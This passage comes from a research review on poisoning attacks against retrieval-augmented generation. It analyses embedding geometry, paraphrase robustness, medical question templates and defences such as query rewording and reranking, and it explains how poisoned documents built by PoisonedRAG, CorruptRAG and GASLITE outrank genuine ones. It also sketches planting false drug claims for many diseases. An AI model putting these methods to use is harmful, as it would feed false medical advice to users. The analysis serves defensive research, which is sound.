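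For retrievers that use cosine similarity, geometry limits how far rewording a question can lower the poisoned document's score. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so a smaller angle means a higher score. Schubert (2021) explains in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* that the angle between two embeddings is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third.

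Suppose a poisoned document and a paraphrase lie 40° and 30° from the original question, respectively. The document is then between 10° and 70° from the paraphrase. Its cosine similarity is 0.77 to the original question and between 0.34 and 0.98 to the paraphrase. If the k-th best clean document is more than 70° from the paraphrase, the poisoned document must outrank it.

If that clean document is closer than 70°, the result depends on which direction the rewording moves the question. The poisoned document ends up the full 70° away only if the question moves directly away from it. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, where two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If the rewording is unrelated to what separates the document from the original question, the new similarity is about 0.77 × 0.87 = 0.66, or an angle of about 48°. Schubert shows that this product is always the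 midpoint of the possible range of similarities. A real paraphrase could lower the similarity further, for example by dropping a term that the poisoned document's match depends on.

### Measured distances

Xian and colleagues measured how far medical questions lie from their five nearest clean passages in the textbook corpus. Their retrievers rank by dot product, so the table also gives the average dot product between question and passage as a percentage of the question's dot product with itself. The study prints the label MedQA twice. The second probably means PubMedQA, so the table marks that row PubMedQA.

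| Question set | Contriever, angle | Contriever, share of self-product | MedCPT, angle | MedCPT, share of self-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 71° | 28% | 48° | 53% |
| MedQA | 72° | 15% | 41° | 69% |
| BioASQ | 72° | 23% | 49° | 52% |
| PubMedQA (probably) | 69° | 28% | 52° | 45% |
| MedMCQA | 71° | 25% | 53° | 46% |

If clean documents are at about 70°, as for Contriever, the poisoned document in the example would score about the same as them in the worst case and much higher at 48°. If they are at 41° to 53°, as for MedCPT, the poisoned document might not score high enough to be retrieved even at 48°. An attack with the same poisoned document and paraphrase could therefore succeed with one retriever and fail with the other.

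However, the example's 40° and 30° are invented, and both angles would also differ between retrievers. The result also depends on the distance between the question and the poisoned document, which depends on how far the appended text moves the document's embedding. If only the distance to clean documents mattered, copying the question should work better with Contriever than with MedCPT. In the medical study, it worked worse with Contriever on three of the five question sets, even with exact wording.

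In the test by Gadey and colleagues, rewording the queries lowered their average similarity to planted code samples from 0.772 to 0.724, or from an angle of about 39° to about 44°. If rewording moved the queries in directions unrelated to the planted code, the paraphrases were about 20° from the originals, because 0.772 times the cosine of 20° is about 0.724. By that estimate, the 30° in the example is a fairly large change of wording.

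This loss pushed none of the samples out of the top three. But Gadey and colleagues don't report the clean samples' similarities, which would show how much margin was left. The model that rescored the candidates could also have moved planted samples back up after they lost places in the first ranking.

Rankings give indirect evidence that poisoned documents often score higher than they need to for retrieval. *BiRD* (2026) ranked five PoisonedRAG documents against the 20 most relevant clean documents for each HotpotQA question. With all three retrievers tested, the poisoned documents clustered at the top. A document that ranks first can fall several places and still be in the top five, although its rank doesn't show how small a drop in score would move it down that far.

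### The "orthogonal augmentation" explanation

Xian and colleagues offer a geometric reason why a copied question still matches after the attacker appends unrelated text to it. Let q be the question, p the appended text and q + p the two joined together. They propose that if E(q) and E(p) are close to perpendicular, then

E(q + p) ≈ E(q) + v, where E(q) · v ≈ 0

and therefore

E(q) · E(q + p) ≈ E(q) · E(q)

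In a property called orthogonal augmentation, appending text to a question shifts its embedding in a direction roughly perpendicular to the question's embedding. The poisoned document is the question plus the appended text, so the question's dot product with it stays about as high as the question's dot product with itself. Clean documents score much lower, so the retriever ranks the poisoned document above them.

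The researchers tested this idea by appending three sets of texts to questions from MedQA. The sets differed in length and in similarity to the questions. The table gives the averages.

| Retriever and set of texts | Question · itself | Question · appended text | Change in question's score after appending | Angle between question and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, set 1 | 2.95 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 99.1° |
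| Contriever, set 2 | 2.95 | 1.53 | 0.07 | 96.8° |
| Contriever, set 3 | 2.95 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 92.5° |
| MedCPT, set 1 | 88.8 | 84.4 | 1.64 | 97.2° |
| MedCPT, set 2 | 88.8 | 72.8 | 1.21 | 98.9° |
| MedCPT, set 3 | 88.8 | 62.5 | 0.42 | 95.9° |

As predicted, appending text changed the average score little, by less than 5% in every row. But the prediction assumed that the question and the appended text had nearly perpendicular embeddings, meaning a dot product near zero, and this was mostly untrue. With MedCPT, their dot product was 70% to 95% of the question's dot product with itself. Only the third Contriever set, at 15%, came close to perpendicular. The score held up whether or not the embeddings were nearly perpendicular, so perpendicularity can't be the main reason.

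As Xian and colleagues point out, the change in score shrinks as the appended text becomes less similar to the question, but the differences are small compared with the variation the study reports. The MedCPT angles also don't move steadily towards 90°.

The last two columns are also hard to reconcile. For a single question and text, an angle above 90° means a negative dot product, yet all the average changes are positive. This can happen if a few large positive products outweigh many small negative ones, but the reported variation makes that unlikely for the first Contriever set, where most of the angles appear to exceed 90° and most of the products appear to be positive. The table may give the sizes of the changes without their signs, in which case appending text slightly lowered the scores.

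A simpler explanation is that the embedding hardly moved. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle, so the averages allow a rough estimate of the length of the shift. The estimate is 5% to 15% of the length of the question's embedding for MedCPT and 20% to 39% for Contriever. A shift of 15% can't lower the question's score by more than 15%. For MedQA with MedCPT, that would leave the poisoned document with at least 85% of the question's self-product, while the nearest clean passages average 69%.

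MedQA is a poor test of why the attack would work on short questions, because its questions are long and a few appended sentences may change their embeddings very little. BioASQ questions are much shorter. With Contriever and the textbook corpus, the inner product of a BioASQ question's embedding with itself averaged 4.4, compared with 1.02 for the question and its nearest clean passages. The poisoned documents reached the top two for only 62% of the questions, though they would have done so almost every time if their scores had stayed near 4.4. For the other questions, the appended text must usually have removed most of the score, unless documents planted for different questions took the top two places.

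Sung and colleagues also found that appended text can weaken the match. With bge-small as the retriever, documents containing the query and malicious instructions damaged the ranking no more than documents containing only the query, and on NFCorpus, a medical collection with short queries, they damaged it less. The effect depends on the type of retriever. The keyword method BM25 responded mainly to the copied query, while a statistical model of meaning and a hybrid of the two also responded to the appended text.

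Even where orthogonal augmentation holds, it explains only why the exact question retrieves the document. For a reworded question q′, the score is

E(q′) · E(q + p) ≈ E(q′) · E(q) + E(q′) · v

The first term stays high if the paraphrase is close to the original. The second term can be positive or negative, because v is perpendicular to the original question but not necessarily to the paraphrase. A negative second term reduces the margin.

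With cosine similarity, a sideways shift lowers the score even for the original question because it widens the angle. A shift 0.84 times as long as the question's embedding produces the 40° angle in the worked example. That shift would leave the dot product unchanged but lower the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.77.

Xian and colleagues' second explanation is that the nearest clean documents are not very close to the questions. This explanation has better support, and it also applies to paraphrases, as long as the clean documents don't match the new wording much better than the original.

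### One document for many questions

An attacker who knows only the topic needs a document that beats the clean documents for many different questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif show that this task can be reduced to matching a single embedding. Like Zhong and colleagues, they use a document's average score over n sample questions. Every term in that average is a product with E(d), so E(d) can be taken out as a common factor, and the average becomes

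(1/n) × [E(q₁) + … + E(qₙ)] · E(d)

A document's average dot product with a set of question embeddings equals its dot product with their mean. The same is true of average cosine similarity when every embedding has length one. Among document embeddings of equal length, one that points in the same direction as the mean has the highest average similarity to the questions.

That document succeeds only if it also scores higher than the clean documents for the individual questions. The table shows the best case for two kinds of group, using embeddings of length one. Any two questions are 30° apart in the tight groups, like the paraphrase in the earlier example, and 90° apart in the scattered groups.

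| Group | Document's score with each question | Angle to each question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 questions, 30° apart | 0.95 | 17° |
| 10 questions, 30° apart | 0.94 | 20° |
| 3 questions, 90° apart | 0.58 | 55° |
| 10 questions, 90° apart | 0.32 | 72° |

If the k-th best clean document lies at 50°, one poisoned document can be retrieved for every question in either tight group. It can't be retrieved for all three scattered questions, because moving it closer to one moves it away from another. If the clean document lies at 70°, one poisoned document can be retrieved for all three scattered questions, but still not for all of the ten. The number of questions one document can be retrieved for therefore depends on how similar the questions are and how well the clean documents match them.

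Paraphrases of one question form a tight group, so a document built for one of them should often work for the rest. Questions about a disease's causes, treatment and prognosis form a looser group. Questions across all subjects are even more scattered, which is consistent with GASLITE's much lower success on them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages built from varied MS MARCO questions also worked especially well on narrow collections, such as those covering finance or scientific claims. A narrow collection covers a small region of the embedding space, so a passage that happens to lie near that region can match many of its questions.

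The attacker wants to outscore the k-th clean document on as many questions as possible, and the average score only approximates that goal. Suppose the k-th clean document scores 0.5 on each of three questions. A poisoned document that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.67 but reaches the top-k for only two of them. One that scores 0.6 on all three has a lower average but reaches the top-k for every question. Still, the average is a good approximation in practice. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE's success on held-out questions closely tracked the average score as it rose while the program improved its passages.

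To create several passages, GASLITE groups similar sample questions and aims one passage at each group's mean. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that methods that also used the scores of clean documents did slightly better in some tests with few passages, but generally did worse. An attacker can therefore do well without knowing the margin for each question.

### Why retrievers differ

*Divide and Doubt* tested the same questions and poisoned passages with three retrievers. On average across two datasets, 85.9% of the poisoned passages reached the top five with Contriever, 81.1% with ANCE and 42.6% with a version of DPR. The success rate can therefore be about twice as high with one retriever as with another, even when the questions are worded the same way.

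Ben-Tov and Sharif link some of these differences to the scoring method. With the dot product, a longer embedding raises a document's score for every question less than 90° away. For a question embedding of length 1, a document embedding of length 2 at 70° scores 0.68, while one of length 1 at 50° scores only 0.64. The worked example's guarantee therefore holds for dot products only if the document embeddings have similar lengths. The length of the question's embedding doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every document's score equally.

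Dot-product scores can increase with the length of a passage's embedding, and GASLITE exploits this. Against retrievers that use the dot product, its passages had much longer embeddings than ordinary text, and the attack did better where they were longest. With Contriever, a passage containing a copy of the query scored 1.41 on average, while a GASLITE passage scored 3.45. With E5, which uses cosine similarity and so cannot give a score above 1, the averages were 0.88 and 0.97.

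Retrievers that use the dot product were more vulnerable overall, but E5 was easier to attack on a single topic than two of them. One of the two was ANCE, which standardises its embeddings in a final step, and this probably leaves little room to increase their length. Of the two versions of MPNet, the one that uses the dot product was about twice as easy to attack with ten passages. The two versions also combine token outputs in different ways, so the dot product may not explain the whole difference.

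Among retrievers that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found a link between the success of the GASLITE attack and how evenly texts spread through the embedding space. If embeddings pointed equally in all directions, two random texts would have a similarity near zero, but some retrievers crowd all texts into a narrow range of directions. The average similarity between a random query and an unrelated statement was 0.69 with E5, 0.40 with GTR-T5 and close to zero with MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet. GASLITE's success on single topics followed the same order.

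Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest this is because an attacker needs more passages to cover questions that spread over a wider region. This is plausible, but crowding also raises the scores of clean documents, so it doesn't automatically increase the poisoned document's margin over them. The pattern is also based on only a few retrievers, which differ in other ways. MiniLM, for example, has about a fifth as many parameters as E5 and produces embeddings half as long. Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a correlation and leave its cause to later work.

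Crowding also makes angles hard to compare between retrievers. A similarity of 0.69 in E5 corresponds to an angle of 47°, which in MiniLM would indicate a fairly close match. MedCPT may be crowded too. Xian and colleagues found that the least similar set of appended texts had an average product of 62.5 with the MedQA questions, only slightly below the 63.7 for the nearest textbook passages. MedCPT's small angles to clean documents therefore don't show that it finds better passages than Contriever.

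### Contriever's unusual weakness

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that Contriever's training is one cause of its unusual weakness. Of their nine main retrievers, it was the only one whose developers hadn't trained it on MS MARCO, the collection used in the attacks. On a standard measure of ranking quality on MS MARCO, Contriever scored 21%, compared with 37% to 42% for the others. When a retriever ranks relevant clean documents poorly, a poisoned document can outrank them more easily.

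Copying the query worked far less often against Contriever-MS, the version with extra MS MARCO training, which supports this explanation for simple attacks. But GASLITE did about equally well against both versions on single topics, so the extra training did little against passages optimised for the retriever under attack. Those passages' long embeddings could explain why.

The size of k, the number of passages retrieved, also matters. With Contriever, the passages that copied the query ranked first for only 59% of queries, although nearly all reached the top ten. With Arctic, they ranked first for 84% of queries. Contriever may therefore not appear to be the weakest retriever in an experiment that counts only the top one or two results.

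The paraphrase tests of PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, and those in PoisonArena, all used Contriever. If Contriever gives poisoned documents an unusually large margin, these tests underestimate how much rewording weakens attacks on other retrievers. Contriever can't explain all the small losses, however, because the code and caption attacks also survived rewording with other retrievers. In the medical study, rewording MMLU-Med questions weakened the attack about as much with Contriever as with SPECTER.

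## Whether standard question formats make medicine an easier target

Xian and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily find suitable medical questions because real ones "tend to follow very standard patterns". They cite no study of medical queries, and their test with synthetic questions used the same questions to build the documents and to search for them. Standard formats probably help an attacker by making whole questions easier to guess. But there is little evidence that a document built for one disease gets retrieved for another just because the two questions have the same form.

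### Three ways a question can resemble the target

"Similar structure" can mean at least three things. The table applies them to the trigeminal neuralgia example.

| Relation to the target query | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target query | "What is the drug of choice for trigeminal neuralgia?" | Carbamazepine |
| Same question, reworded | "Which medicine should I try first for trigeminal neuralgia?" | Carbamazepine |
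| Another question about the same fact | "Is carbamazepine the first-line drug for trigeminal neuralgia?" | Yes |
| Same template, different subject | "What is the drug of choice for absence seizures?" | Ethosuximide |

Suppose the poisoned document names the wrong drug for trigeminal neuralgia. If the user rewords the question, the language model only has to repeat the false claim. If the user asks whether carbamazepine is the first-line drug, the model has to infer from the document that the answer is no. If the user asks about absence seizures, the document contains no answer, so it can't work as the attacker intended. It could still push a genuine document out of the top-k, or an error-prone model might apply the false claim to absence seizures.

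Most published tests of reworded questions found that attacks keep most of their success, with the Confundo experiments as the main exception. There is much less evidence on the other two relations.

### Another question about the same fact

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called CorruptRAG, in which the attacker plants one document per question. The attacker begins the document with a copy of the target query, as in PoisonedRAG, then disputes the correct answer and asserts their own.

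The basic version places the question and the two answers side by side. Zhang and colleagues say this limits the attack. If the target query is "What century do we live in?" and the attacker's answer is the 19th century, a user who asks "Are we living in the 19th century?" will still get the correct answer, "no". They therefore designed a second version, in which a language model rewrites the text as a fluent statement of the false fact. They say this version also affects related questions.

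However, they report no success rate for such questions with either version. They tested both versions on the target queries and on paraphrases, using 100 questions from each of three collections, with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o mini as the answering model. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs), with a single PoisonedRAG document for comparison.

| Attack, one document per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
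|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, basic | 97% → 91% | 98% → 95% | 92% → 74% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent | 95% → 90% | 97% → 96% | 96% → 79% |
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 65% | 83% → 84% | 69% → 54% |

The fluent version lost about as much as the basic one when the questions were reworded, so these results give no sign that it generalises better. They don't rule it out either, because the fluent version is meant to help when the form of the answer changes, and a paraphrase keeps that form the same. The PoisonedRAG row shows that a single document containing the copied question can survive rewording when the system stores it whole, so planting only one document doesn't by itself explain the large losses in the Confundo experiments.

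The failure in the century example probably arises after retrieval, since the two questions share most of their words and the system would probably retrieve the document for both. But the basic document gives "the 19th century" as an answer without stating a fact that the model could apply to a yes/no question. A full sentence should be easier to apply. The example is also extreme because a language model can name the current century without looking it up, so it might answer correctly whatever the document says. A question about the usual drug for an uncommon disease would be a fairer test.

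Questions about the same fact also vary widely. "Is carbamazepine the first-line drug for trigeminal neuralgia?" is close to the target query. "Which facial pain disorder is carbamazepine the usual first treatment for?" reverses it and leaves out the name of the disease. "What blood tests are needed before starting the usual drug for trigeminal neuralgia?" depends on the fact without asking for it. A CorruptRAG document might be retrieved for all three because it names the correct drug in order to dispute it, but that doesn't mean it would change the answers.

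The closest medical test is the single-fact version of the MIRAGE attack on BioASQ, but many of its practice questions were probably near-paraphrases of the real ones. Later work has not tested CorruptRAG without the exact query wording. *Architecture Matters* (2026) reimplements the fluent version with a newer language model, but each document still begins with the target query.

### The same template with a different subject

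Zou and colleagues tested whether PoisonedRAG documents affect questions the attacker didn't target. They drew 100 such questions at random from Natural Questions and repeated this ten times, for 1,000 questions in all. With the black-box attack, planted documents were among the retrieved texts for 0.3% of the questions and affected none of the answers. With the white-box attack, they were among the retrieved texts for 0.9% of the questions and affected 0.4% of the answers.

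These low rates are good evidence that a question doesn't retrieve a poisoned document just because it is short, factual and in English. They are weaker evidence about templates, because Zou and colleagues didn't select non-target questions that shared a template with a target. In the black-box test, three of 1,000 questions retrieved a planted document. If only ten of the 1,000 shared a template with a target, all three could have been among those ten, a rate of 30%. The test also seems to have used only ten target questions at a time, so the targets would have covered few templates.

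Zou and colleagues quote one of the affected questions, "How many seasons are in Star Wars The Clone Wars?" It retrieved a document built for a question about how many Death Stars there are in Star Wars. They attribute such cases to shared keywords or context, and "Star Wars" is the most obvious shared keyword here. But both questions also begin with "How many", so we can't tell from this example whether the match came from their subject or their form.

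Three of the MS MARCO examples printed in the CorruptRAG paper ask which county a town is in: Yucaipa in California, Trinidad in Colorado and Scottsboro in Alabama. Each town has its own document naming a false county. As Zhang and colleagues define the attack, the documents for all the targets go into the same corpus, but in all three cases the system gave the false answer meant for that town. If it also retrieved the documents for other towns, the model didn't use them. Three chosen examples that weren't designed as a test prove little, but they fit the view that the subject of the question determines which false claim the model adopts.

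The examples also show that medicine isn't the only field with standard templates. MS MARCO questions come from Bing's search logs, and at least three of the 100 questions that Zhang and colleagues picked at random ask for a county. An attacker could exploit a template in geography just as well.

### GASLITE's results on narrow collections

Ben-Tov and Sharif report that their GASLITE passages did especially well on two narrow collections, SciFact (scientific claims, mostly biomedical) and FiQA (finance). If medical questions are similarly narrow, medicine might be easier to attack.

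But shared templates can't explain the SciFact result, because SciFact's queries are statements, such as a claim that a treatment has some effect, while the queries used to build the passages were mostly web questions. SciFact's narrow subject and small corpus are better explanations. It contains only about 5,200 abstracts, compared with about 58,000 passages in FiQA and 8.8 million in MS MARCO. If Ben-Tov and Sharif added all 100 passages, about one document in 50 in the SciFact corpus was poisoned, compared with one in 88,000 in MS MARCO. A test on the full PubMed collection would keep the subject fairly narrow but remove the advantage of a tiny corpus.

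Other results do not show that medicine is especially vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked eight topics separately, and only one, "vaccine", was about health. For that topic, they report the share of held-out queries for which one of ten planted passages reached the top ten in each of three newer retrievers.

| Retriever | "Vaccine" | Average of eight topics |
|---|---|---|
| Stella | 13% | 20% |
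| Qwen3-Embedding, small version | 40% | 43% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 36% | 53% |

Attacks on the topic "vaccine" were less successful than average with all three retrievers, and with two of them only one other topic was harder to attack. One topic can't represent all of medicine, and questions about vaccines may be unusually varied. In the 2023 experiments by Zhong and colleagues, COVID-19 research queries were also slightly harder to attack than finance or Quora questions.

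Short medical questions don't look much easier to attack than ordinary web searches when the attacker uses the simpler method of copying the question into a document. With Contriever, these documents ranked first for 59% of MS MARCO queries and reached the top two for about 60% of BioASQ and 64% of MedMCQA questions. The comparison is rough because the corpora and the added texts differ, so small gaps aren't meaningful.

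### How standard medical questions are

The template "What is the drug of choice for X?" comes from research on doctors' questions. Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2000), in *A Taxonomy of Generic Clinical Questions*, sorted 1,396 questions about patient care from 152 primary care doctors in Iowa and Oregon into 64 generic types. The three most common were:

- "What is the drug of choice for condition x?" (11%)
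- "What is the cause of symptom x?" (8%)
- "What test is indicated in situation x?" (8%)

These findings partly support Xian and colleagues. A short list of types covers a large share of what doctors want to know, and an attacker could use it as a guide. However, the types describe a question's purpose, not its wording. A doctor who asked what to give someone with a particular infection could be counted under "drug of choice" without using that phrase. The types were also not easy to apply. When eleven people classified a sample of 100 questions, their average agreement was only 55%. If trained readers often disagree about which type a question fits, the wording can't be very uniform.

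Doctors also learn a format called PICO, which stands for patient or problem, intervention, comparison and outcome. A full PICO question might ask whether carbamazepine relieves pain better than oxcarbazepine in adults with trigeminal neuralgia. In *Evaluation of PICO as a Knowledge Representation for Clinical Questions*, Huang, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) analysed 59 primary care questions and found that only two contained all four elements. PICO therefore reflects how doctors are taught to ask questions more than how they ask them. An attacker would also have more to guess with a full PICO question, since it names two treatments and an outcome as well as the disease.

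Exam questions such as those in MedQA are the most standardised, but most of their text is details that change from patient to patient. An attacker may know the order of those details and still be unable to write the question in advance.

What people type into search tools is even less uniform. In *Understanding PubMed User Search Behavior through Log Analysis* (2009), Islamaj Dogan, Murray and colleagues studied a month of PubMed searches, more than 58 million queries. The most frequent kinds were searches for an author, a gene or protein, or a disease. Many PubMed users are researchers, so this isn't a sample of clinical questions, but someone who types a disease and a drug into a search box isn't using a question template.

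Patients' messages to chatbots can also be less complete than examination questions. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to decide what to do, in most cases with a chatbot's help. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. Participants had a written description to work from, so real patients may leave out even more.

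For *"What's Up, Doc?"*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 real conversations about health. Users often gave incomplete context, and some asked leading questions, which suggest an answer. A leading question about a treatment is often a yes/no question about a fact, much like the one that defeats the basic version of CorruptRAG. Attackers may therefore face such questions regularly, which makes the missing test more important.

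None of these studies measured how far real questions lie from a template in a retriever's embedding space. Records of what doctors type into a retrieval-based medical assistant would be the most useful evidence, because doctors are the users Xian and colleagues have in mind.

### Guessing questions and grouping them

A standard format could help an attacker by making questions guessable, so that the attacker can write out the likely ones in advance. It could also group questions on different subjects close together in the embedding space, so that one document works for many of them.

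An attacker who can guess the questions doesn't need an attack on one subject to work on another. The attacker takes the template "What is the drug of choice for X?", fills in 1,000 diseases, and plants a document for each with a false claim about that disease. When a doctor asks about one of them, the wording will either match the planted question or paraphrase it, and attacks often succeed in both cases. The template saves the attacker the work of finding questions, but the attacker still has to supply each disease and false answer, so the number of documents grows with the number of diseases.

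Only 11% of the doctors' questions in the study by Ely and colleagues asked for a drug of choice, so even documents for every disease would miss about eight in nine questions. The other two common types are harder to fill in. Diseases have standard names and appear in published lists, but a "situation" in which a doctor needs a test can be almost anything. The attacker might still do well without covering most questions, because someone who wants to promote one drug needs to cover only the diseases it could plausibly treat.

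Grouping would be a greater danger, because one document could then affect questions about diseases the attacker never considered. As with the mean of sample queries, this works only if the questions lie close together compared with their distance from clean documents. Geng and colleagues note that even when the attacker knows the questions, a text optimised for a group of them may work for some and fail for others.

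Xian and colleagues drew two separate batches of MedQA questions at random and found an angle of about 70° between their embeddings, but they don't name the retriever. With Contriever, the nearest clean textbook passages were 72° from MedQA questions on average. If the 70° also comes from Contriever, two exam questions on different subjects are about as far apart as a question and its best textbook passages. The shared exam format evidently doesn't make the questions' embeddings cluster tightly.

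Contriever's scores depend on the length of the embeddings as well as the angle between them, so two documents at the same angle to a question can rank differently. Two embeddings of equal length that are 70° apart have a dot product about 34% of either one's product with itself. Xian and colleagues give the average product of a MedQA question with itself as 11.6 in one table and 2.95 in another. A copied question would therefore score about 4.0 for a different question using the first figure and about 1.0 using the second, while the nearest textbook passages average 1.7. A document built for one patient could outrank genuine passages for another only if the first figure is right.

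If the first figure is right, the likely cause is question length. Xian and colleagues observed that Contriever gives longer texts embeddings with larger norms, and MedQA questions are very long. Short "drug of choice" questions wouldn't have this advantage. PoisonedRAG's test on non-target questions also used Contriever, which retrieved almost no poisoned documents for questions they weren't built for. That is more direct evidence than an estimate from angles, although the test used general questions and a much larger corpus than the textbooks.

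An attacker with white-box access could try to craft a passage that matches many questions in the same format, which ordinary documents don't do. GASLITE found passages that matched many questions containing the word "mortgage", and an attacker could run the same program on questions containing "drug of choice". This might work on some retrievers, but the shared word in the published tests was the subject of the questions, which a retriever has to recognise to find a useful document. A retriever that gave as much weight to "drug of choice" as to "trigeminal neuralgia" would return documents about the wrong disease, so training should discourage this. Even a passage that matched the format could carry only a general message, such as a link, and not false advice about each disease.

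### Competition from genuine medical documents

Medicine also has a large literature, and many genuine documents that state the correct treatment for a common disease can compete with an attacker's texts. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of such competition on general questions by adding five texts with the correct answer for each target query and raising the number of retrieved texts from five to ten.

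| Attack, one document per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG, basic | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

The extra texts almost eliminated the effect of a single ordinary false passage, but CorruptRAG kept most of its success. CorruptRAG's documents include a warning about sources that give the correct answer and a reason to disregard those sources. This could be a particular problem in medicine, where recommendations do change and a good assistant should prefer newer ones. A large literature therefore protects against some attacks much better than others, and rare diseases have the least protection because few documents exist about them.

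### A direct test of template transfer

Researchers could test template transfer with methods they already use. They would choose one template, such as "What is the drug of choice for X?", and two sets of diseases. For each disease in the first set, they would plant a document containing a copied question and a false claim. They would then search with questions about the second set, for which they had planted nothing, and count how often any planted document appeared in the top-k results.

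The result would mean little without a control, so the researchers should also ask about the same held-out diseases in a different form, such as "Which medicine should I try first for X?", and leave the planted documents unchanged. If planted documents were retrieved for 6% of the questions that used the template and 1% of those that didn't, the template would account for the difference. They could also rebuild the documents around the second form and use the first as the control, in case one wording retrieves more documents of every kind.

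The held-out diseases should be medically remote from the targets. Trigeminal neuralgia and absence seizures would be a poor pair, because carbamazepine treats both trigeminal neuralgia and some forms of epilepsy, so a document about it might be retrieved for either disease. The test would need several hundred held-out diseases, since even zero out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The corpus should be the full PubMed collection, and the retrievers should include MedCPT and keyword matching as well as a general embedding model.

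A white-box version would optimise passages on template questions about half of the diseases and test them on questions about the other half. To find out whether medicine is special, the researchers could run the same experiment on "What county is X in?", with towns in place of diseases and a corpus of similar size. With little extra work, the medical experiment could also test other questions about the same fact. The researchers would add a yes/no question and a reversed question for each disease used in the optimisation, and record the answers as well as the rankings.

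## Whether rewriting queries or screening documents stops the transfer

In published tests, having a language model reword every query before the search usually lowers an attack's success rate by only a few percentage points. If attacks depended on a query's exact words, rewording would stop most of them. Screening the retrieved documents works better, but the strictest methods also discard good evidence.

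### Rewording every query

Zou and colleagues had already found rewording to be a weak defence against PoisonedRAG. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* covers many more attacks. In its tests, GPT-4o mini reworded each question, Contriever retrieved the top five texts for the new version, and GPT-4o mini used those texts to answer that version. The reported retrieval scores imply that the researchers planted five texts per question.

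The table gives ASRs, in percentages, before and after rewording for 100 questions from each collection. SQuAD contains questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. AGGD is a variant of white-box PoisonedRAG with a more efficient optimiser. In prompt injection, the planted text gives the model an instruction instead of false evidence.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | BoolQ | SQuAD |
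|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 → 62 | 81 → 79 | 81 → 73 | 65 → 52 | 91 → 84 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64 → 63 | 79 → 80 | 78 → 65 | 68 → 54 | 89 → 89 |
| AGGD | 51 → 60 | 82 → 78 | 63 → 59 | 68 → 55 | 91 → 89 |
| CorruptRAG, basic | 89 → 96 | 100 → 99 | 76 → 77 | 84 → 94 | 99 → 97 |
| CorruptRAG, fluent | 88 → 83 | 99 → 99 | 96 → 88 | 91 → 87 | 96 → 91 |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94 → 93 | 99 → 99 | 90 → 87 | 94 → 95 | 100 → 95 |
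| Prompt injection, white-box | 97 → 94 | 100 → 99 | 93 → 78 | 96 → 93 | 99 → 95 |

Over all 35 pairs, the mean ASR fell from 86% to 82%. ASR fell in 25 pairs, by at most 15 points, stayed the same in four and rose in six. With 100 questions per cell, many of the smaller changes could be chance, but a system using this defence would still give the attacker's answer to most of the target questions.

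Three of the rises are fairly large, at seven to ten points. The retrieval scores for reworded questions might explain them, but the benchmark doesn't report those scores.

Rewording queries does weaken attacks that depend on particular words, such as AgentPoison, which relies on a trigger string. The benchmark's version tries to make the system reply "I don't know". Rewording lowered its success rate from 99% to 48% on Natural Questions, and from 100% to 25% on HotpotQA, 32% on MS MARCO, 81% on BoolQ and 19% on SQuAD. The paraphrases presumably altered or dropped the trigger.

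Rewording the queries may itself cause some of the remaining refusals. The Phantom attack failed in the same tests, with none of its planted texts retrieved and no refusals. Once the system reworded the queries, it refused to answer 30% of the Natural Questions set, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 69%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o mini garbled questions that contained an odd trigger word. Rewording can therefore lower accuracy, though the drop should be smaller for ordinary questions.

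### Rewording when genuine documents compete

The benchmark also has versions of each collection with extra correct texts. The medium version adds five texts per target question, each of which supports the right answer and begins with a copy of the question. The attacks, the retriever, the answering model and the method of rewording all stay the same, so the results can be compared across versions. The table averages the ASR over the five collections.

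| Attack | Ordinary corpus, original → reworded | Five extra correct texts, original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 76% → 70% | 23% → 19% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent | 94% → 90% | 55% → 38% |

Rewording queries lowered the fluent CorruptRAG attack's success rate by about 4 points in the ordinary corpus and 17 in the expanded one. Part of this drop comes from BoolQ's yes/no questions, where the scoring may exaggerate the effect, but without them the drop in the expanded corpus is still 14 points. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by slightly fewer points than CorruptRAG's in the expanded corpus, but by a larger proportion.

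This is some of the best evidence that an attack's margin over genuine documents determines how much wording matters. It may also help explain the large losses in the Confundo experiments. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since genuine documents don't normally open with the user's question. But the questions copied into the genuine documents also match a reworded question less well, so they give those documents no obvious advantage after rewording.

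Rewording queries therefore helps operators most where planted documents already tend to fail, and least on subjects with few good sources, where operators most need the help.

### Adding a reranker

Many systems search in two stages. The retriever picks a long list of candidates, and a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together, chooses the few that reach the language model. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this second stage stops poisoning in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. They used 500 questions from Natural Questions and planted five poisoned texts for each. The reranker, a small model called MiniLM, reduced 100 candidates to five. They had trained it on 1,000 ordinary examples, none of them attacks.

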